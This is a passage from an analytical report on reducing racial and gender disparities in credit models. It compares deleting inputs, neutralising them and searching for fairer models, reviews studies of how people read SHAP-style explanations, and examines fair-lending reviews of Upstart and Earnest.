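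Two responses deleted the inputs most related to the disparity, as Blattner and Spiess describe in a short 2022 paper on this part of the study. Another changed how much weight each past borrower had in training. Three methods automated the search for a fairer model:

- The researchers' own method added the SMD to the quantity that training minimises, so the new objective was prediction error plus a multiple of the SMD. Raising the multiple produces a series of models with smaller gaps and, usually, lower accuracy.
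- A company's method combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess the applicant's group and the credit model is penalised when it succeeds.
- Another method tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using group data, leaving a separate team to measure the disparity of each resulting model.

For the boosted trees, one of the two deletion strategies reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate. The other reduced accuracy without improving the AIR. Changing the training weights had almost no effect, perhaps because there were only four different weights.

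The automated methods did much better. With a cutoff at a 20% predicted probability of default, the starting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of other applicants, an AIR of about 0.72. The fairest alternatives from the three methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and approvals of other applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points. More of the approved applicants would have defaulted, and the false-approval rate for minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. Blattner and Spiess estimate the overall trade-off as a gain of roughly 0.10 in AIR for a loss of 0.025 in AUC.

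Deletion looked better for the logistic regression, where it sometimes improved both accuracy and the AIR. But the companies had recommended deleting so many of this model's inputs that the researchers used a selection procedure to choose replacements from the rest of the credit file, so some of the improvement may come from the new inputs. One company also deleted inputs from a credit model it had built itself, which substantially improved the AIR with a small loss of accuracy. However, the original model was less accurate than competing models in the study, and the SMD did not improve in the same way.

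The researchers then tested the models on a new set of applicants with a larger minority share, 30% instead of 20%, and higher default rates. Accuracy and fairness both fell, but the alternatives from the automated methods kept most of their advantage over the starting models. The companies also used the new data to search for more alternatives. Without group labels for these applicants, the automated methods lost another 0.01 to 0.02 of AUC at the same level of fairness.

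Other studies of deletion have found similar limits. When Atif and Giudici deleted loan purpose from their logistic regression of New York mortgage decisions, its AUC fell by 0.076, from an already modest 0.679. Prediction errors still differed significantly between racial groups after every deletion they list. For the random forest, deleting the minority share of the neighbourhood's population reduced their corrected test statistic the most of any listed deletion, but only from 19 to 13. Outside credit, *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) used SHAP on a dataset about reoffending and found that the number of prior offences was unusually important for a subgroup of mostly Native American and African American men. Deleting that input and retraining the model reduced the disparity moderately but noticeably lowered accuracy.

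### Why neutralising and retraining give different answers

Suppose a model calculates risk as 4x1 + x2. Both inputs are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all applicants. The protected group's average is 1 higher on each, so the score gap is 5. Neutralising x1 removes its contribution of 4 and leaves a gap of 1.

If the lender deletes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x2 to predict what x1 used to contribute. Suppose people who are 1 higher on x2 are, on average, 0.9 higher on x1. The weight on x2 then rises from 1 to 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, and so does the gap. The attribution of 4 to x1 correctly described the original model, but it predicts the effect of neutralising x1, not of deleting it and retraining.

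Reweighting applicants to give both groups the same distribution of x1 also brings their averages on x2 close together, because the two inputs are closely related. The gap would then fall to about 0.1. An input can therefore pass the reweighting check that Blattner and Spiess used and still be a poor choice for deletion.

However, the fall from 5 to 1 overstates the benefit of neutralising. Without x1, both new scores depend only on x2, so they rank applicants in the same order. If the lender adjusts its cutoffs to approve the same number of people, it approves the same people with either score. Neutralising can only do better if the model has something else to rank people by. Suppose it also has a third standardised input, x3, with a weight of 2. This input is unrelated to the other two and has the same average in both groups.

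| Model | Score | Score gap | SMD | Correlation with original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4x1 + x2 + 2x3 | 5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| x1 neutralised | x2 + 2x3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| x1 deleted, model retrained | 4.6x2 + 2x3 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Neutralising now halves the SMD, because x3 has more influence on the ranking. Neutralising also makes the scores much less like the original ones, so the neutralised model will be less accurate if the original model predicted default well. Retraining restores most of the accuracy by recovering most of the information in x1, including the part that separates the groups.

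This mechanism is probably stronger in the bureau data. The larger bureau models had 652 inputs, many of them close substitutes, whereas the German tree used 14 and the Taiwanese model 13. But the mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained models passed the test for seven of the ten candidates that Hurlin and colleagues examined.

Much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results comes from the sizes of the gaps. The German tree's implied gap was about 6 points, and the boosted trees in the bureau study had a gap of 22 points at the 20% cutoff. Reducing each gap by 2 points would turn the German result from a fail into a pass, but the bureau model would still approve minority applicants far less often. Hurlin and colleagues tested whether the gap was still statistically significant, while Blattner and Spiess measured how much it shrank.

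Whether a gap passes a significance test also depends on the sample size. A gap of 4 points can pass in the small German Credit dataset, but a gap of little more than 2 points would fail among the 8,575 Taiwanese test clients. A lender with a million applicants would fail with a gap too small to matter. A non-significant difference is not evidence that the groups are treated equally, so a report of a successful change should give the size of the gap before and after, with a margin of error.

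The studies also examine different protected characteristics, race in the bureau data and gender in the Taiwanese data. In the bureau data, default rates differed by about 10 percentage points between minority and other applicants. A retrained model that correctly predicts each group's average default rate will reproduce this difference in its scores, whichever inputs it uses. Hurlin and colleagues suggest that gender has little connection with default in the Taiwanese data, so a retrained model would have less of a gap to reproduce. The bureau study did not test neutralising the drivers, so it does not show whether that would have worked better on a large racial gap.

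### Excluding inputs before training

Some proposals would remove suspect inputs before the lender builds a model. The best known is the input accountability test, which Bartlett and co-authors proposed in 2021 and Hurlin and colleagues describe briefly. For each input, the analyst fits a regression linking it to the outcome the lender wants to predict. If the residual, the part the regression leaves unexplained, has a statistically significant correlation with the protected characteristic, the lender excludes the input.

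The test is meant to keep inputs that are connected with the group only through their connection with repayment, and an attribution can't establish whether that is the case. But the test relies on statistical significance, so its strictness depends on the sample size. With several hundred thousand borrowers, a very slight correlation is enough to exclude an input, while a strong one might not reach significance in a small lender's data.

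Testing inputs one at a time also misses combinations. The store card and the old credit file from the earlier example would both pass if the two groups defaulted equally often, even though together they identify every applicant's group. Excluding an input can also fail the same way as deleting it after training. If x1 fails the test and x2 passes, the lender trains a model on x2 and gets the gap of 4.6.

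Blattner and Spiess say their results add to the evidence that restricting inputs has limits, as Gillis and others have argued on theoretical, legal and empirical grounds. They favour setting a target for the disparity and searching for models that meet it. They also cite a proposal to "stress test" a finished model on hypothetical groups of applicants before the lender uses it. This measures the disparity directly, without requiring anyone to decide which inputs are acceptable.

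An older method from Pope and Sydnor (2011), which Hurlin and colleagues also describe, keeps the inputs but changes their weights. The analyst fits a regression that includes the protected characteristic, so the weights on the other inputs no longer reflect their role as proxies for it. The lender then makes predictions using only those weights. This method doesn't require identifying which inputs drive the disparity, but any gap due to real differences between groups in the other inputs remains.

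### Searching for a fairer model

Deleting inputs is still the usual way to reduce a disparity. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in US fair lending, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most of those who discussed reducing a disparity said their main method was "drop-one", in which they delete each input in turn, retrain the model and compare the results. A few described building thousands of models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best-performing model.

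Drop-one is safer than deleting whatever an explanation tool ranks first, because the lender measures the disparity after each deletion and can reject changes that don't help. But it only tests removing one whole input at a time, so it can miss better models that a search adjusting all the weights together could find. In the three-input example, halving the weights on x1 and x2 would lower the SMD from 0.94 to 0.79, and the new scores would have a correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. Deleting x1 and retraining lowers the SMD only to 0.92, with a correlation of 0.94. Cutting both weights to a fifth of their original values would give the same SMD as neutralising x1, 0.45, with a correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.72.

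A wider search doesn't remove the trade-off between disparity and accuracy. In the bureau study, the typical improvement of 0.10 in the AIR came with a drop of 0.025 in AUC. Even from a perfect AUC of 1, that would be a loss of 2.5%, more than the 1–2% that the lenders in the interviews allowed. A lender with that limit would have to choose a model from the series with a smaller AIR improvement. Automated methods that use group data in training can also raise disparate-treatment concerns, which may limit the methods a lender is willing to try.

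Naming the drivers could still make a search more efficient. In the three-input example, the attributions show that x1 and x2 produce the gap and x3 does not, so they indicate which weights to reduce. *FairSHAP* (2025) similarly uses attributions to choose which values in the training data to alter before retraining. This reduced its measure of unfairness by up to 80% on German Credit, but by only about 5% on a dataset with many inputs. That is discouraging for lenders with hundreds of inputs, who most need help deciding where to look. The bureau study did not test whether a list of drivers would have helped its automated methods find better models, or find them faster.

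## How analysts and applicants read attributions

An attribution affects a lending decision only after somebody reads it, and people can draw the wrong conclusion even from one that is correct and stable. Surveys give some idea of how many firms use attributions, and interviews and experiments show what data scientists, applicants and members of the public do with them.

### How many firms use them

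For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms about their use of AI. Three-quarters already used it. Of those, 81% used at least one explainability method, 72% used feature importance and 64% used Shapley values (about half of all respondents). Shapley values may be widely used partly because gradient boosting was the most common type of model, and fast Shapley calculations exist for decision trees.

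The survey doesn't show what firms use these methods for. The respondents included insurers, investment firms and payment companies as well as banks, and they most often used AI to improve internal processes, protect against cyberattacks and detect fraud. A firm that uses Shapley values to debug a fraud detector counts the same as one that uses them to investigate a gap in loan approvals. Separately, 34% of firms reported AI-specific practices for data ethics, bias and fairness, and another 40% relied on their general practices. Either could range from a written policy to a full statistical analysis.

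Among firms using AI or planning to, 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used and 46% said they understood them only partly, mainly because they had bought systems from other companies. This problem has probably grown. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises results from 196 firms in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series. Third-party products made up 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although the regulators warn against direct comparisons because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. A lender that buys its credit model may receive a list of drivers from the vendor but not the access it needs to change an input and rerun the model.

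### How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

More than half of the firms in the 2024 survey used three or more explainability methods, so their analysts have to decide what to do when the methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used tools such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the results often conflicted.

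The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten inputs. They saw a conflict if two methods listed different inputs (21 people), gave the same input opposite signs (19) or ranked the inputs in a different order (18). All but one thought attribution sizes were not comparable between methods. This is reasonable for LIME and SHAP, which measure different things. But reading only the order is risky when studying a disparity, because an input can keep its rank while its share of the disparity falls almost to zero.

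One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted towards approval. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. However, both explain the same prediction by the same model, so the conflict is a reason to find out how the model treats bankruptcy, for example by removing it from the applicant's file and rerunning the model. If the model does treat bankruptcy as a good sign, choosing the more plausible explanation would hide that fault.

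Krishna and colleagues then tested how people choose between explanations that disagree. They showed 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, five pairs each of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations. The explanations were for predictions by a seven-input neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick either explanation or say that it depended. They picked SHAP in about 67% of the cases where it was an option. They picked a simpler method, which multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output, in only 7%.

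Participants gave three main reasons for their choices. A third of the answers cited the method's theory or publication date, with some people preferring newer methods. About as many said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. The task had no correct answers, so it can't show how often people chose badly. But the best method depends on what the reader wants to know, and none of these reasons addresses that. For example, when Bilodeau and colleagues used SHAP to predict the effects of small changes, it did little better than guessing, while LIME did much better on some datasets.

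Intuition is a particularly poor guide to the source of a disparity. An analyst who saw two conflicting lists of inputs for the German loan data, for example, would probably have trusted the one without the telephone input.

The paper reports that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them. This figure is based on only 14 people, those in the second study who said they met disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing the method with the best documentation, and five had no way to resolve disagreements. The other two suggested measuring fidelity, which is better but not enough on its own, because Shanklin and colleagues proved that different measures of fidelity can favour different attributions.

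Krishna and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors, which found that data scientists poorly understood interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to debug models. Both studies are dated, and data scientists may have become more careful since, but they still show that technical training alone did not prevent these mistakes. Neither result shows how a lender's review team would perform. The people choosing between explanations worked alone on single predictions about defendants and couldn't rerun the model, whereas members of a review team can rerun it and challenge each other's interpretations.

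### Whether applicants can spot a wrong decision

Applicants read explanations for a different purpose: to find out whether the lender made a mistake in their own case. *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 8,860 UK adults could do this. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five invented cases and chose whether to accept or challenge the lender's decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

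The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data list, which served as the control, showed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. It did not show how the algorithm used the data.
- The importance list showed only the inputs the algorithm considered, how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt the application. This is the closest of the four to an attribution.
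- The combined version added the sources and averages to the importance list.
- The last version also included the algorithm's exact decision rule.

Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on debt-collection accounts, despite the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit. In the third, it did not use relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

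The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each case correctly with the data list, and how many percentage points higher or lower it was with the other explanations. The last row shows how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

| | Data list | Importance list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
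| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant input ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident of challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The importance list made people slightly better at noticing wrong data but worse at noticing bad reasoning. Most people seemed to understand the list, since about 85% of those who saw it could name the most important input, compared with 67% of those who saw the data list, which didn't contain this information. Those who saw the importance list were also more confident, although their judgments were less accurate.

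Belton and colleagues hypothesize that when people see how an algorithm works, they check whether it followed its own logic and forget to ask whether that logic is sensible. The results for the decision rule fit this hypothesis. Adding the rule to the combined version reduced the proportion of people who noticed the reliance on one input from 71% to 59%. But the experiment was not designed to test why the explanations had these effects.

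An attribution divides a disparity among the inputs the model already uses, so a review team could find a business reason for every input and approve the model without considering what it leaves out. Suppose the model doesn't use rent payments, and many reliable borrowers in the protected group have a good record of paying rent but little other credit history. Including rent payments might narrow the disparity, but they won't appear in an attribution for the existing model.

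The experiment is better evidence about applicants than about reviewers because its participants were members of the public. Three of the five decisions they saw were wrong, presumably a far higher share than in real lending. Every group received some explanation, so the results don't show whether an importance list is better or worse than no explanation. None of the errors concerned a protected group, and an applicant who sees only one decision can't detect a disparity between groups.

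### Whether readers notice an unfair model

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people recognise a biased model and correct its decisions. They used real loans from Prosper, a US lending website, but gave each borrower an invented gender, assigned so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time. The model used gender directly for some participants. For others it used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

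The 350 US participants each saw ten applicants with the model's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, a ratio of women to men of 0.67. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. The model was a logistic regression and the bars came directly from its weights, so the study tested how people read accurate attributions.

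People who saw the chart were significantly more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but the chart made no significant difference when the model used university as a proxy. That proxy was unusually easy to spot, because many people would recognise the name of a women's college. Few readers would guess that a store card and an old credit file could together reveal an applicant's group.

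The chart made the decisions less equal in both versions. People who saw it accepted fewer women, and in the gender version the acceptance rate for men did not change significantly. So even those who could see that the model was using gender tended to follow its predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of questioning it.

The chart also made people's predictions more accurate, partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers had made women less likely to repay in the data, so anyone who followed the model's bias would tend to score better. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations would have the same effect when a model underestimates how many women repay.

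After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the usual minimum of 80%. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcodes for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

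Without the chart, telling people about the bias had no significant effect on their views or decisions. Also telling them about the associations between universities and gender made more people see the model as unfair, but did not make their decisions significantly more equal. In the university version, people who had both the chart and the new information became more aware of the unfairness and accepted more women. The chart showed them which input was affecting each prediction, and the disclosure gave them a reason to object to it. But every participant received some disclosure before the second round, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

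Other experiments contradict the general claim that explanations make decisions fairer. Goyal and colleagues describe one by Wang and co-authors in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers removed the model's predictions and explanations. In another, by Schoeffer and co-authors, people who saw that a model used protected characteristics considered it less fair and overruled it more often, including when this made the decisions less fair. Noticing a protected characteristic may therefore make people suspicious of a model without helping them decide which predictions to change.

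The type of explanation also affects whether people think a model is fair. Dodge and co-authors found that explanations of individual cases, such as the outcomes of similar applicants, helped people notice unfair differences between cases. General descriptions of how the model used its inputs made people more confident that they understood it and more likely to consider it fair. If lenders' reviewers react the same way, a ranked list of drivers for the whole model could reassure them when they should be checking further.

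A review team usually knows the size of the disparity before it looks at the attributions, so it is most like the participants who had both the chart and the disclosure. Their results suggest that a report to reviewers should put each input's association with the protected group next to its share of the gap. But none of these experiments tested compliance staff or model validators, who have more expertise than the public and more reason to want a model approved. Black and colleagues interviewed fair-lending professionals about how they work, but the interviews did not test how accurately they read attributions. A lender could test its own reviewers by giving them attributions from several models, some with a planted proxy, and counting how many proxies they find.

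## What reviews of lenders in operation have found

Much of the public evidence about credit models in use comes from disputes, because lenders rarely publish their models. The records are unusually detailed for two US companies, the online lending platform Upstart and the student lender Earnest. In both cases critics blamed particular inputs and the company changed or removed them, but neither record includes a comparison of the disparity before and after the change.

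### Swapping one college for another

Upstart uses machine learning to predict default from credit files and less traditional data, including education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, tested whether an applicant's college affected the price of a loan. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart, describes the test in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title.

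SBPC asked Upstart's website for quotes on behalf of a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. SBPC changed the college and kept income, employment and savings the same. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

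Upstart replied that SBPC had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months using one person's credit report. It said that both the credit report and the model had changed in that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half of the 26 hypothetical applicants. SBPC answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its report covered.

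Even by Upstart's account, half of the difference remains, so the college probably did affect the price. But the test changed one input for one borrower, so it can't show how much of a gap between racial groups that input explains. That also depends on where applicants of each group studied and on everything else in their files.

*Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review by a group of US senators, reports that Upstart sorted colleges into eight groups by the average admission-test score of their incoming students and used these groups as an input to its credit model. The lowest group had 999 colleges and the highest had seven. The senators argued that this could disadvantage minority applicants, who more often attend colleges with lower average scores.

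Upstart denied that its model discriminated and said the model increased approvals for minority borrowers. In results Upstart gave the CFPB, the model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, with increases of 23% to 29% across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. The CFPB did not replicate the analysis. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the model was free of discrimination, because approvals can rise for every group while the disparity between groups remains. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, and a new model raises each rate by a quarter. The rates become 62.5% and 37.5%, but the AIR stays at 0.60 and the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 25.

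Upstart then stopped using test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model therefore treats it as if its graduates earned $55,000, which is 10% above the average for other colleges.

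Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so the public record doesn't show whether the test-score groups accounted for much of the racial gap, or whether replacing them reduced it.

### A disparity that persisted

Upstart, SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as independent monitor in December 2020. The firm worked with statistical and machine-learning consultants and had access to Upstart's data, but its public reports leave out many of the figures.

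According to Relman Colfax's second report (2021), Upstart's model predicts the chances of default and early repayment, and a pricing program turns the predictions into an interest rate. Upstart makes an offer if the rate is below a partner bank's maximum. A disparity in the predictions may therefore lead to a larger gap in approvals at a bank with a low maximum, which refuses more applicants, and a larger gap in prices at a bank with a high maximum, which approves more of them. An analyst who measured how much each input contributes to the approval gap alone could miss much of the disparity at a bank with a high maximum.

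The monitor used surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each person belonged to each racial group, and counted people in proportion to those probabilities. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor considered a difference worth investigating if it was statistically significant and either the AIR was below 0.90 or the SMD was above 0.30.

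In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found the same for the third quarter of 2021, when the disparity in the model's scores was also above the threshold. In Upstart's own figures for early 2022, the AIR for Black applicants was again below 0.90.

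The monitor stressed that such a disparity does not by itself break the law and is not unusual in credit models. National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* that Upstart called the disparity an industry-wide challenge reflecting decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, and described its model as one of the fairest on the market.

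### Testing for proxies

The monitor looked for proxies separately, mostly without using attributions. It trained new models to predict an applicant's group from Upstart's inputs and compared their predictions with guesses based only on group sizes. The results for sex and age are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual group members it finds. A perfect score is 1.

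| Characteristic predicted | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax considered the improvement of 0.1 for sex too small to matter in practice. It then measured how well each input alone distinguished the groups, and no input passed the usual threshold for sex. The improvement may therefore come from many weak signals combined. In the earlier tests for race and national origin, no single input was a meaningful predictor either.

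The monitor acknowledged that these tests can't detect proxies the model forms by combining inputs, like the store card and old credit file in the earlier example, so it could not rule out proxies.

Several inputs predicted whether an applicant was 62 or over. To find out whether they were useful only for that reason, the monitor trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those inputs. Removing them had a small but statistically significant effect on performance in at least one of the two age groups, so the inputs contained information about repayment besides the borrower's age group.

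This comparison within groups provides evidence that an attribution can't. But the monitor defines a close proxy as an input whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its link with a protected characteristic. A small effect within an age group is evidence against "solely" but much weaker evidence against "largely", because most of the input's value could still come from distinguishing older borrowers from younger ones.

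Some of the inputs that predicted age came from a category of non-credit data that the public report does not name. At the end of the investigation, Upstart calculated SHAP values for these inputs on a sample of 100,000 applicants and found that their average and median contributions were nearly identical for older and younger people. Relman Colfax took this as further evidence that the inputs were not acting solely as proxies for age.

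If the calculation is right, these inputs added almost nothing to the difference in average scores between the two age groups. It is weaker evidence about whether they are proxies for age. An input that the model barely uses would have nearly identical contributions in both groups even if it were a proxy, and Mougan Navarro's counterexample shows that two inputs with identical average attributions can together reveal the group. The report also doesn't specify the reference data, and the company under review supplied the calculation.

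Upstart already limited how far inputs such as the year of an applicant's latest degree could distinguish older people. A lender can do this by, for example, treating every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old. The monitor, Relman Colfax, recommended a stricter limit for graduation year because unconventional inputs seem riskier, not because the tests had found this one to be a proxy. Upstart adopted the stricter limit.

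### The disagreement over a fairer model

The monitor looked for an LDA by retraining the core of Upstart's model with many combinations of inputs and settings, measuring accuracy and disparity each time. This search did not require knowing which inputs drove the disparity, and the public report doesn't say which inputs the best alternatives left out.

Two alternatives stood out, and the table compares them with Upstart's model at the time. The error measure is confidential, but a higher number means less accurate predictions.

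| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error (points) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either model would have raised its direct income while reducing its funders' expected profit. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct. Relman Colfax doubted this, because a check on past loans suggested all three models predicted too many defaults. Model 2 performed as well as the existing model at predicting default alone, without early repayment.

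The monitor, Relman Colfax, favoured Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax instead recommended using the same procedure for future models. Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but did not accept the rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

An invented example shows the disagreement. Each model is tested on five parts of the data:

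| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 484 | 495 | 506 | 515 | 525 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The monitor's method is based on how uncertain the current model's average error is. The standard error here is about 7 points, so an average between 493 and 507 would be unsurprising. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average error, 505, is within that range. Upstart's method compares the two models on each part. The alternative has a larger error on every part, by almost the same amount, so Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate and reject it.

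Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same easy and difficult parts of the data. But the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business, and even a consistent difference can be too small to matter.

The monitor's range doesn't measure business importance either, because it depends on how much testing the lender does. For Upstart's model, the range was 10 points either side of the average when five parts were used. With 15 parts, it would have been about 5 points either side, although Relman Colfax thought that was probably too narrow. Model 2 was inside both ranges, but only just inside the narrower one. With enough tests, the range could become so narrow that almost no alternative would qualify.

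Relman Colfax also tested whether a small loss of accuracy would last. It trained two models on older loans, one with a smaller disparity. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the later data. This supports the monitor's position, but the monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans, so those loans were not a fully independent check.

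Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, did not persuade each other, according to the monitor's final report (2024). Upstart argued that the monitor's rule would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and that its banks and investors are especially sensitive to errors in predicted risk. The monitor replied that lenders who insist that a fairer model be equally accurate would rarely if ever adopt one, since developers have usually optimised the existing model for accuracy. It agreed that a court might side with Upstart.

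Upstart said that its method, a form of the adversarial debiasing described earlier, could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart planned to use the method when the AIR fell below 0.80, and in some other cases where the model overpredicted default for a protected group. Otherwise, it would use a more traditional search when the AIR was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor also did not check whether Model 2 would have predicted less accurately for some groups.

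### Reading a lender's rules

The case against Earnest concerned a much simpler model. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Disparate Impact Lives*). The settlement document, the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and said it had not broken state or federal law. It settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court tested the evidence.

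Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Its staff chose the inputs and weights that they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which students from a college default on their loans. It had its own subscore, which the model added to the applicant's total. Anyone who could read the scorecard could see how much the college's default rate had lowered an applicant's score, without using SHAP or a similar tool.

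The attorney general alleged that this subscore led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement gives no figures for the disparity and does not explain how investigators calculated it. It also says that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its chosen inputs predicted repayment. If so, the company would have had difficulty justifying the input on business grounds, however much of the disparity it accounted for.

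Regulators had been suspicious of cohort default rates for years. In 2007, New York's attorney general compared their use to mortgage redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods. The CFPB warned in 2012 that minority students were concentrated at colleges with higher default rates. In 2014, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, took action against Sallie Mae Bank for using these rates to price student loans. Investigators examining Earnest's model therefore had good reason to check this input first.

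A second allegation concerned a rule outside the credit model. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor holders of a green card, the US permanent residence permit. It refused them before the full application, without assessing whether they could repay. An attribution for the model would not have revealed the rule, because the model did not make these refusals, so a reviewer had to examine the whole decision process to find it.

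Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model's recommendations on approvals and prices, and the attorney general alleged that applicants in similar financial positions sometimes received different outcomes. Earnest later designed another model at least partly to replicate decisions from the refinancing business. If those decisions were biased, an explainability tool could correctly identify the inputs the new model used to reproduce them without showing that the bias came from the decisions.

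An analyst who counted Earnest's recorded reasons for refusing applicants, instead of examining the model, would have underestimated the role of education. According to the settlement, employees picked the reasons from a menu that at times lacked some educational inputs, including the cohort default rate. They picked a different reason when the real one was missing.

The settlement bars Earnest from using cohort default rates or school rankings in its models, and from automatically refusing people without a green card. It also requires annual testing for discrimination. But the company had stopped using the cohort default rate almost eight years earlier, and the settlement does not include data on whether the racial gap shrank after that change. Another input could have taken over much of the rate's effect, as happened in the research on deleting inputs and retraining.

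### How reviewers found the inputs, and which cases became public

In these records, reviewers raised concerns about five specific inputs or rules:

| Lender | Input or rule | How reviewers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart | College test-score groups | Changing the college in quote requests, and the company's description of its model |
| Upstart | Graduation year | Models that predict age, and a test of each input |
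| Earnest | Cohort default rate | Reading the scorecard |
| Earnest | Immigration status | Reading the rules for automatic refusal |
| Climb Credit | Course of study | The company's description of its lending process |

Climb Credit, a student lender, was one of six companies the senators questioned. It estimated what applicants would earn after their course and used the estimate to decide whether they could afford the loan. The company said it checked that its partner courses led to higher earnings. The senators considered the input risky because courses differ in their racial and gender make-up. Climb Credit told them it did not test for disparate impact.

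None of the five came from SHAP or a similar tool. SHAP was used only on Upstart's unnamed inputs, where it helped to ease suspicion about them. Such a tool might help most with a model like Upstart's, which the company said had more than 1,500 inputs, but the monitor could find a fairer alternative without ranking the drivers.

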